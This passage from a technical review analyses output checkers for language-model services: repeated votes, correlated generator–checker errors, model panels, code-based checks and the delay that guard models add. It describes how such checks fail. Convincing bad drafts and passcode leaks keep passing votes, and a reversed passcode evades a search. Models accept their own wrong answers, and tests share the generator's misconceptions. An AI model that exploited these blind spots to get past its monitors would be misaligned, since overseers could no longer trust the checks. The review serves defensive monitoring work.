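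An operator who upgrades the generator therefore can't assume that the old miss rate still holds. Resetting the threshold may be enough if the checker gives a score, but a set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to reset. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to check wrong mathematics answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, about what chance would produce.

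### Several votes on the same draft

Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no amount of compute can raise accuracy above the ceiling, while Watts and Sokol argue that their loop can make bad outputs as rare as the operator likes. Both can be right because they use the extra compute differently. Stroebl and colleagues generate more drafts but keep the checker fixed. Watts and Sokol have the checker vote several times on each draft, which in effect creates a new checker with a different miss rate and ceiling.

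Suppose that n votes take place on each draft and the draft needs at least k approvals. If the votes are independent, a draft that wins each vote with probability a passes with probability

p(a) = Σ C(n, i) a^i (1 − a)^(n − i),

where the sum runs from i = k to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i votes out of n. Putting p_b = p(a_b) and p_g = p(a_g) into the earlier formula gives the share of shown drafts that are bad:

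b·p_b / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g).

If one vote costs c_r times as much as one draft, the average cost of an answer, in multiples of a single unchecked draft, is

(1 + n·c_r) / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g).

The table applies these formulas to the mathematics task.

| Approvals needed | Good drafts rejected | Shown answers that are bad | Drafts per answer | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 62% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
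| 1 of 1 | 27% | 32% | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 3 of 6 | 5% | 15% | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 4 of 6 | 20% | 3.7% | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| 3 of 3 | 61% | 3.6% | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| 5 of 6 | 52% | 0.6% | 5.4 | 14.9 |
| 6 of 6 | 85% | 0.08% | 17.5 | 48.3 |

A strict rule can reject most of the good drafts and still work, because the system generates more. Rejecting a good draft uses extra compute, but the user sees any bad draft that the rule accepts.

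Requiring unanimous approval takes more computation than some rules that are almost as strict. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all t independent checks must approve, the odds that a draft is bad are multiplied by (a_b/a_g)^t, where a_b and a_g are the probabilities that a check approves a bad draft and a good draft. In the mathematics task, requiring three unanimous votes reduces these odds from 1.63 to 0.037. Requiring four approvals out of six achieves almost the same result with about 70% of the computation, because one or two mistaken rejections no longer discard a good draft.

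Watts and Sokol ran the loop with six votes until 1,000 drafts had passed. On the mathematics task, this took 2,405 drafts, and 15.6% of the answers that passed were wrong (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 17.8%). Their formula had predicted 15.5%. Each answer that passed cost 6.61 times as much as an unchecked answer, compared with a predicted 6.42. On the passcode task, 3.2% of the replies that passed leaked information about the code, compared with a predicted 2.2%.

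The published paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but the results fit a threshold of three. With four, the formula predicts 3.7% wrong answers on the mathematics task, and only 31% of drafts would pass. In the experiment, 42% of drafts passed, close to the 43% expected with three. An earlier version from 2024 probably explains the mismatch. In that version, Watts and Sokol counted disapprovals, and four out of six triggered a new draft, so three approvals were enough to pass. The published version counts approvals instead but still gives the number as four.

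A system can also run the votes one at a time and stop as soon as the outcome is certain. If a draft needs three approvals out of six, voting stops at the third approval or the fourth rejection. On the mathematics task, this would take an average of 4.5 votes per draft instead of six and lower the cost from about 6.5 to 5.4, without changing which drafts pass. The user would wait longer than if all six votes ran at once.

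### Bad drafts that keep passing

The formulas above assume that every bad draft has the same chance of approval, which seems to have been false in the passcode experiment. The loop generated 1,137 replies and rejected 137, of which 136 were leaks. Another 32 leaks passed, so 19% of the 168 leaks got through. If the six votes had been independent, only 8% should have. The overall prediction of 2.2% came as close as it did partly because the generator leaked in only 15% of replies in this run, compared with the 22% measured beforehand.

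This is probably because some leaks are harder to spot than others. If half of all bad drafts had a 40% chance of approval in each vote and the other half had a 1% chance, the average would be about 20%, much as in the mathematics task. With four approvals out of six required, about 9% of these bad drafts would pass, compared with 2% if they all had the average chance. Nearly all of those that passed would come from the more convincing half.

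Watts and Sokol's second prediction method allows for this. They sample real drafts, measure each one's approval rate separately, and calculate the probability p_j that draft j passes. The share of shown drafts that are bad is the sum of p_j over the bad drafts divided by the sum over all drafts. With this method, they predicted 17.2% for the mathematics experiment and 4.2% for the passcode experiment, both slightly above the measured rates.

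The two methods differ little at six votes, but the gap is large at lower failure rates. The table shows the extra compute needed to make bad answers ten times rarer and the total needed to reach one bad answer in a trillion, both in multiples of the compute for an unchecked answer.

| | Same rate for all bad drafts | Separate rate for each draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, each tenfold improvement | 3.84 | 9.91 |
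| Mathematics, one in a trillion | 50 | 109 |
| Passcode, each tenfold improvement | 3.52 | 13.4 |
| Passcode, one in a trillion | 41 | 160 |

Even with the more cautious method, each tenfold improvement takes the same amount of extra computation, which is the basis for the claim that bad outputs can become arbitrarily rare. Watts and Sokol prove that this claim holds in the long run if the output with the highest approval rate is safe. If that output is bad, adding votes and tightening the threshold eventually selects it almost every time.

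The condition held among the drafts they sampled, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify it for every possible output. Their figure of one in a trillion rests on 100 drafts for one task and 50 for the other. Suppose that one mathematics draft in 1,000 were a wrong answer that every vote approved. A sample of 100 drafts would contain no such draft about 90% of the time. With 38% of drafts good, at least one shown answer in about 380 would then be wrong under any voting rule. The experiments support the formulas down to a failure rate of a few per cent, and the figures below that are extrapolated.

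### How much repeated votes are worth

Each of those experiments used a single prompt. Across many questions, repeated votes by the same model are far from independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times at temperature 0.7.

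They measured the correlation ρ between votes on the same answer, after separating correct from incorrect answers. At 0 the votes are independent, and at 1 every vote repeats the first. N correlated votes carry as much information as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 means that even unlimited votes are worth no more than two. On the main set of questions, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93 across all models and prompts, and ten votes were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. The table gives the results for three of the models with the standard prompt. Only the column for ten votes is a direct measurement.

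| Checker | ρ | 3 votes | 10 votes | 20 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

Larger models were no more independent than smaller ones. The models' own ratings of each question's difficulty explained little of the correlation.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found the same problem in a test where models had to pick the better of two answers. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between errors was 0.94 or higher for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. A formula that assumed independent votes was typically off by 8 percentage points on this test, and one that gave each question its own rate of correct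 votes by less than one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) puts the point of diminishing returns at around 20 votes, but on Zhang and Martinez's figures, most of the benefit of adding votes has been gained well before that.

Repeated votes remove the randomness in a checker's verdict on a draft. They help when the checker passes a good draft on some tries and fails it on others, but if it has misread the draft, more votes will repeat the error. Adding different models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models are worth 2.18 independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten at 3.51.

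### When extra votes lower the ceiling

More votes can even make the shown answers worse. Iyengar works out when this happens under majority voting. Let T_k be the share of good drafts that win a majority of k votes, and F_k the share of bad drafts that do. Compared with a single vote, k votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

that is, when voting increases the approval of bad drafts by a larger factor than the approval of good ones.

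Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of drafts are good. Of the bad drafts, 60% are convincing and have a 75% chance of winning each vote, while the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single vote therefore passes 47% of bad drafts. Taking the majority of very many votes passes 60%, because all the convincing ones win. If 90% of the good drafts always win and 10% never do, extra votes don't change how many good drafts pass. They therefore lower the ceiling, which is the share of passing drafts that are good, from 56% to 50%.

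The outcome changes if the checker is merely unsure about good drafts. Suppose each good draft wins 60% of votes. A single vote then passes 60% of good drafts, while taking the majority of many votes passes them all. Approval rises by a factor of 1.67 for good drafts but only 1.28 for bad ones, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

To see which case is more common, Iyengar used published verdicts by eight language models on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each vote came from one of the eight models, chosen at random.

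| Change from one vote to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Approval of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Questions on which the ceiling fell or rose | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Average ceiling | 72%, unchanged | 57% to 64% |
| Good answers shown, in percentage points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got approval from at least six of the eight models. A majority vote approves nearly all of these, and even a rule requiring six approvals out of eight would let them through, so taking nine votes per draft wasted compute there. On GPQA, the models disagreed more about wrong answers, so voting filtered some of them out, and the gain grew from 1.2 points with four drafts to 4.8 with 64.

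Both sets consist of hard questions with definite answers, and they provide little evidence of how voting would work on leaked secrets or harmful advice. An operator can test this by having the checker vote several times on each of a sample of labelled drafts. If most of the misses come from a few bad drafts that the checker approves in nearly every vote, the operator needs a better checker, such as one that can see the relevant policy.

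### Scores, thresholds and early stopping

If the checker gives a score, the system can instead generate a fixed number of drafts and show the one with the highest score. The ceiling on accuracy is then the precision at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average precision of everything that passes. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score from a group of scoring models was right 86 to 93% of the time, depending on the number of drafts, compared with about 81% for answers that passed the language-model judges. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answers were evidently not the most reliable, since they were right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for answers that a single judge approved.

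The right threshold depends on how many drafts the system may generate. Iyengar studied a software agent that tried to fix real bugs in programs, with a language model that scored each fix for correctness. With only one attempt, the agent resolved 32.5% of the bugs when the system showed every fix, but 25.1% when it showed only fixes scoring above 0.5, because the checker also rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again. A lenient threshold was best with two attempts, and a stricter one was best with four or more. In this comparison, a wrong fix counts as no worse than no fix. If a wrong answer would do real damage, a strict threshold may be justified even for a single draft.

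Once a draft has passed a yes-or-no check, generating more drafts and choosing at random among those that pass cannot improve the result. In simulations on programming contest problems, stopping at the first draft that passed used 5 to 25% less of the budget, with about the same success rate. Using the leftover budget on problems that still had no answer raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points.

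Iyengar proposes choosing the generator, the number of drafts and the number of votes together, using a small set of labelled drafts to estimate how often the generator is right and which errors the checker repeats. In tests on problems outside that set, the best version of this method came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always voting nine times, fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. The labelled sample has to resemble what the service will face. When Iyengar used results from the oldest of 175 software agents to predict how often the newer ones would succeed, every prediction method gave estimates that were far too low if the sample was small.

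## Errors that generator and checker share

The checker's miss rate, which depends on the generator as well as the checker, limits what resampling can achieve. A checker may reject most false statements but still pass the ones a particular generator writes, because both models learned the same falsehood or misread the question in the same way. When this happens, the two models agree and the operator gets no warning of the error.

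### How often two models err together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, have two models label the same false claims as true or false. If the first model wrongly accepts a share p1 of the claims and the second a share p2, the share that both accept is

FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2)).

FA stands for false agreement, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap because the models tend to fail on the same claims.

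Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. The first term is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The second is ρ × 0.300 × 0.218, which comes to 2.0% when ρ is 0.3, so both models accept about 2.5% of false claims. The total cannot exceed 5%, the share that the better model accepts. It reaches 5% when ρ is 0.69, where the other model also accepts every false claim that the better model accepts.

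Now let the first model be the generator and the second the checker.

| Correlation | False claims that both accept | Generator's errors that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 50% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows, so a test on randomly chosen falsehoods would show a 5% miss rate each time. But the checker could miss up to half of this generator's errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore requires testing a checker on the generator's own errors, not on synthetic errors or errors collected from other models.

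### Mixing model families

Operators often choose a checker from a different developer, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets included simple factual statements, questions that invite misconceptions, and film reviews. The researchers took each model's verdict from its text output and from two types of linear probe on its activations. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the logistic probe learns the weights that best separate the two.

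| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Shared errors, same family | Shared errors, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. By the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so a reduction of this size would lower the share accepted by both by roughly one percentage point. Two families had only one model each. These models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average, which offset some of the benefit. Without them, the logistic probes gave 8.4% for both kinds of pair, and the mass-mean figures stayed at 9.8% and 8.9%.

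The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair. An operator therefore learns much more by testing the pair than by looking up who made the two models.

Probes had fewer shared errors than text outputs. When both were set to call claims true equally often, false agreement was 13.3% for the text outputs and 9.1% for the mass-mean probes. But the correlation was no lower, at 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the outputs. Nearly all of the drop in false agreement came from the probes' greater accuracy.

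### Errors that no contradiction exposes

Measuring shared errors normally requires someone to label each claim true or false. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that finds some shared errors without labels. It pairs each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share that error, and software can count these cases without determining which statement is false.

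Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 such pairs. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true statement, so the test detects the error. In the other four, both reject the true statement. Their answers are then as consistent as those of two models that are right, so further contradiction checks on these pairs could not reveal the mistake.

The share of false agreement that the test caught varied between datasets, from 30 to 78% for text outputs and from 5 to 77% for probes. The test catches the least when models answer consistently, which an operator would otherwise want. If both models have wrongly learned that an airline pays refunds after travel, they will accept that claim and reject its opposite, so the test misses their shared error.

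Low confidence can also help identify shared errors. Using logistic probes, Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both models accepted by the confidence of the less certain probe. A randomly chosen false claim had lower confidence than a randomly chosen true one 77% of the time. A detector they trained to find shared errors reached 82% with mass-mean probes, but only 64 to 66% on datasets it had not seen, depending on the probe. Using both models' activations worked no better than using those of the better model alone.

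### From fixed claims to real drafts

The models in that study judged fixed claims rather than each other's drafts, and the researchers warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's writing. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers.

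All six models favoured their own errors, so general leniency doesn't fully explain why they accepted them. The researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each generator's errors were, they found that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. For a model that would accept half of another model's wrong answers, this would mean accepting 70% to 89% of its own.

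When a model answered the question again without seeing its first attempt, it still repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. A fresh session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the model reads the image the same way.

Asking a narrower question worked somewhat better. The software compared the draft with a rival answer, identified a visible detail that would decide between them, and had the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that had passed, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the accepted answers are wrong. The results come from small models and medical images, where checking an answer often means solving the same visual problem again, so they may not apply to text.

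### Why stronger models may share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another to multiple-choice questions. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

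These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure the share of all errors that a second model would miss. They are mainly useful for showing which models resemble each other. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

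Kim and colleagues also used strong models' answers as the key for grading other models. A judge of this kind overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A service that upgrades its generator but keeps an old checker may therefore see more false alarms.

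A checker may miss more errors when the generator is stronger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which a checker rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. Shared misconceptions could explain the gap, but better models also tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two replies 91 to 93% of the time. They come from three companies, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only about 0.07.

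This does not make the small model a better checker. The small models were right only 66% of the time, and the formula shows what that means. Take a generator that is wrong 8% of the time:

| Checker | Error rate | Correlation with generator | Generator's errors exposed | Correct answers disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 40% | 4% |
| Small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 55% | 33% |

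Based on these averages, the small model would catch more of the generator's errors but dispute a third of its correct answers. It could be useful as one vote among several. On a set of comparisons about safety, six leading models reached 67% accuracy by majority vote, and adding five small models raised this to 71%. On the general set, however, the three models from different companies reached 93% by themselves, while the mixed group of eleven reached 92%.

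### Panels that agree and are wrong

A checker that votes repeatedly mostly repeats its own errors, and different models also share errors to a surprising degree. Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models from seven families are worth about two independent votes. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people per item.

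On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel of nine models was right 72% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

The panel did no better than its best judge, which scored 71.8% on the main set. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. An operator would need labelled examples to know in advance which judge was best. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

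Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may arise because models and people use words such as "contradiction" differently. The models applied that label too often, which accounted for about half the cases in which all nine were wrong. These cases still count as errors for an operator who wants outputs to match human judgment, but the estimate of two votes may be too pessimistic for one who needs factual accuracy.

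Judges could also share errors because they receive the same prompt. Yang and colleagues found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges received the same instructions.

Judges with very different designs can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models with two decision models that output only scores, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Both kinds of judge scored the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers checked the scores against human ratings.

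They then looked at the errors that each decision model had made with the most confidence, 84 per model. Three language models judged the same cases and repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time and the Decider's 86.5% of the time, about twice the rates expected if the errors were independent. This is a serious problem for a cascade, which sends only uncertain cases to the second judge. The confident errors never reach the second judge, which would have repeated most of them anyway. In the tests with fast, lower-priced language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

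Some of the errors are open to question here too, because among texts that several people had rated, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on texts where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the human raters had learned, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top grade. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell whether missing conventions, similar training data or something else caused the agreement. Clearer criteria might remove some of these shared errors without changing the model.

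### The case for a second model

A second model can still help as a checker, but less than one might expect from its having a different name and maker. The strongest evidence that it helps comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which tested 37 open models on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Checkers improved the results of resampling most when they came from a different family from the generator, and least when a model checked its own answers. The benefit shrank as the generator's and checker's answers became more alike.

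As models became better at solving the tasks, they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. One reason may be that newer models already check their work while they write, so a separate self-check mostly repeats what they have just done. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and in 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

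These results seem to conflict with those of Gorbett and colleagues, who found almost no benefit from mixing families, but the experiments differ. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs within a family with pairs across families, and never had a model check itself. Their text verdicts were a single word without any reasoning, while the checkers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* worked through each solution first. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where a checker can test a solution step by step. When a second model checks a remembered fact, it can often do little more than compare it with what it learned in training.

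Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviews of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Claude reviewed the pieces, either in the original session or in a fresh one. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed them. The table shows how many planted errors two reviews found between them.

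| First review | Second review | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, original session | Claude, original session | 53 of 150 (35.3%) |
| Claude, fresh session | Claude, fresh session | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude, fresh session | GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 21 more errors than two fresh reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it differs from Claude or because it is a better reviewer. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing drafts by GPT-5.4 as well. If Claude found errors in those drafts that GPT-5.4 missed, the difference between the models would be the more likely explanation.

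The reviewer's ability seems to matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, is a different model from the generator, but it scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. The type of text mattered too. Claude scored highest on code, while every reviewer from another company did better than Claude on the tutorials. The outside reviewers also wrongly reported that some real tools or features did not exist, probably because these were missing from their training data.

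The fresh session by itself made little difference. On a score that combines errors found and false alarms, Claude reached 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, and the difference was not significant. The comparison is also confounded, because only the reviewer in the original session could see the request. Khullar and colleagues found much stronger support for fresh sessions when models rated their own code patches.

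Song reports several problems with the data:

- One set of Claude's reviews had to go, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The other Claude records contain no raw output against which to check them.
- Software matched the findings to the planted errors, partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions. In the run behind the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the software may have given Claude too little credit.
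- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and no record shows which folder it had access to. None of its findings mentioned the answer files, but this does not prove that it never saw them.
- Claude's results varied greatly. Its three fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the first.

The mixed pair still found more errors than two Claude reviews across the other runs (44.7 to 56.7%, compared with 30.0 to 42.7%), so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. In the main run, both reviewers missed 65 of the 150 errors, so together they found 57%. If their successes had been independent, they would have found about 64%.

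### What people miss as well

A human reviewer will not necessarily catch the errors that a model checker misses. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one model-written explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text, and said whether it contained an error. They flagged 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also flagged 16% of the explanations without an error. Models given the same task also found contradictions and invented details much more easily than omissions.

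A reader can notice a contradiction from the text alone, but has to know what should have been there to notice an omission. Software can detect omissions well when the operator can list the required items in advance, as in a release note that must mention every change.

### Checks that do not rest on a model's judgement

Ordinary code does not learn from the text the generator was trained on, so there is no reason to expect it to share the generator's misconceptions. It can replace a model as the checker wherever the standard is precise enough to program.

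| Check | What it can establish | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Whether totals, dates and unit conversions are right | Correct arithmetic on the wrong figures |
| Execution | Whether code runs and passes its tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Source lookup | Whether a quotation, price or reference number matches a stored record | An outdated record, or a real quotation that does not support the claim |
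| Fixed rule | Whether required items are present and forbidden ones absent | The same forbidden content in other words |

A system can recalculate an instalment plan before showing it to a customer, or search a reply for a secret passcode. The search would catch the exact passcode but miss it if it were spelled backwards.

Checking an output against a source is independent of the model only when code makes the comparison. Code can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the airline's policy, but deciding whether the policy supports a paraphrase usually takes a language model, as in SafeShield's faithfulness check. The generator and checker can then misread the same passage, even though neither has to rely on memory for the facts.

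Fixed checks tend to err in predictable directions. Most of the evidence Gupta and Joshi collected comes from training, where the checker has an answer key that a live service usually lacks. In one test on competition mathematics, a rule that compared answers with the key passed no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model used as the checker passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones.

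Such rules often reject good answers because of their format. A simple rule may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, and four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Resampling does not help if the generator always writes the fraction and the rule accepts only the decimal. The operator has to correct the rule or specify the format in the prompt.

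When tests for computer programs err, they usually pass wrong code rather than reject correct code. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed every test for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The attacker was looking for such fixes, so this is not the rate for ordinary drafts.

Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Even this check can confirm only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, not that the theorem matches the question the user asked.

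Fixed checks can also control both drafting and revision. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes reading passages for a given school grade, and code alone accepts or rejects them. The code averages four readability formulas. If the average falls outside the target range, such as grades 6 to 8, the model replaces words or restructures sentences. The code keeps an edit only if it brings the score closer to the target and preserves enough of the source, and it stops after five rounds.

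With a single prompt, 21 to 32% of passages met the reading level, depending on the model, compared with 92.5 to 98.8% with the loop. The tests differed because the single prompts started from a topic and the loop from an existing passage, but the two models tested both ways improved by similar amounts. The result shows that the system can reach a score the operator has chosen, but not that schoolchildren find the passages easier, since the researchers measured success with the same formulas that guided the edits.

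To protect the content, the code calculates

fidelity = 0.45 R(names) + 0.35 R(numbers) + 0.20 R(keywords),

where each R is the share of those items from the source that the new text still contains. An edit normally needs a score of at least 0.72, and some kinds of edit need 0.85. This catches many omissions, but not all of them. If a passage keeps every name and keyword but loses one of its two numbers, it scores 0.45 + 0.175 + 0.20, or 0.825, and can still pass.

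Altered facts are harder to catch. An edit could keep the airline's name, the 90 days and the word "refund", but change "before travel" to "after travel". The score might not fall, and the customer would receive the same kind of false promise that Air Canada's chatbot made. The operator could add a rule for that phrase, but only if they anticipated the mistake.

Having a language model write the rules or tests saves this work but can bring shared errors back. If the generator misunderstands what a program should do and also writes its tests, the program may pass because the tests contain the same misunderstanding. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the correct solution. Another system translated answers into formal statements and proved them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were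 correct, even though a computer had checked the proofs.

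## Delay, compute and good answers blocked

Output checks make users wait, use extra computation and block some good answers. A method can do badly on one of these measures and well on another. Generating ten samples in parallel takes a lot of computation but little extra time, while a probe adds almost no delay or computation but can still block good answers.

### Holding back the whole answer

Suppose a model takes 10 seconds to write an answer and a checker takes 1 second to read it. Without a check, a streaming service shows the first words almost at once. If it holds the answer until the check finishes, the user sees nothing for 11 seconds. If the first draft fails and the second passes, the wait is 22 seconds.

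If each draft takes 11 seconds and 5% of drafts fail, the average wait is 11.6 seconds (11/0.95), but one user in 20 waits at least 22 seconds. The operator could generate two drafts at the same time and show one that passes. Most of these users would then wait only 11 seconds, but every request would use two drafts, when 95% need only one.

OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page in its Guardrails toolkit documentation, describes holding back the answer as the default and recommends streaming only for low-risk uses where speed matters.

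The check itself can take longer in a live service than in a laboratory. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway between applications and models, estimates that a check with Llama Guard 3 8B typically adds about 500 milliseconds per request. Oblakov and colleagues measured 63 milliseconds for the same model on their own hardware. Network traffic and longer texts may explain much of the difference.

A cascade can keep the typical delay short. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes one that the delivery company DoorDash uses to screen messages between couriers and customers, rather than model outputs. A cheap model handles 99.8% of messages and usually responds in under 300 milliseconds. The rest go to a more precise model and can take up to three seconds. Because so few messages reach the second model, it adds at most about six milliseconds to the average delay.

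### Releasing the answer in checked chunks

In the example, writing takes 10 of the 11 seconds, so a faster checker would hardly shorten the wait. Releasing the answer in pieces helps much more. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds each chunk until its check finishes. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives the default interval between checks as 50 characters, so a 3,000-character answer would need about 60 checks. Larger chunks need fewer checks, but the user waits longer for each one.

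In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of timing checks on a model's output by replaying answers at simulated speeds. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. A single check at the end added 36 milliseconds, while pausing the generator to check each chunk added 576 milliseconds.

Their own system lets the generator write the next chunk while the guard model checks the previous one. At up to 160 tokens per second, writing a chunk takes longer than checking one, so only the final check adds delay, again 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the generator gets ahead of the guard and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

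The table applies the same idea to the ten-second answer, assuming 20 chunks that each take 0.5 seconds to write and 0.1 to check.

| Arrangement | First words appear | Answer complete | Unchecked text on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer held back | 11 s | 11 s | None |
| Chunks, generator pauses for each check | 0.6 s | 12 s | None |
| Chunks, generator keeps writing | 0.6 s | 10.1 s | None |
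| Streaming with a monitor alongside | Almost at once | 10 s | Anything shown before the monitor reacts |

Releasing an answer in chunks makes resampling harder. If the twelfth chunk fails, the user has already read eleven, and starting again would mean withdrawing them. The system can replace just the failed chunk, but this may not help if the answer went wrong earlier.

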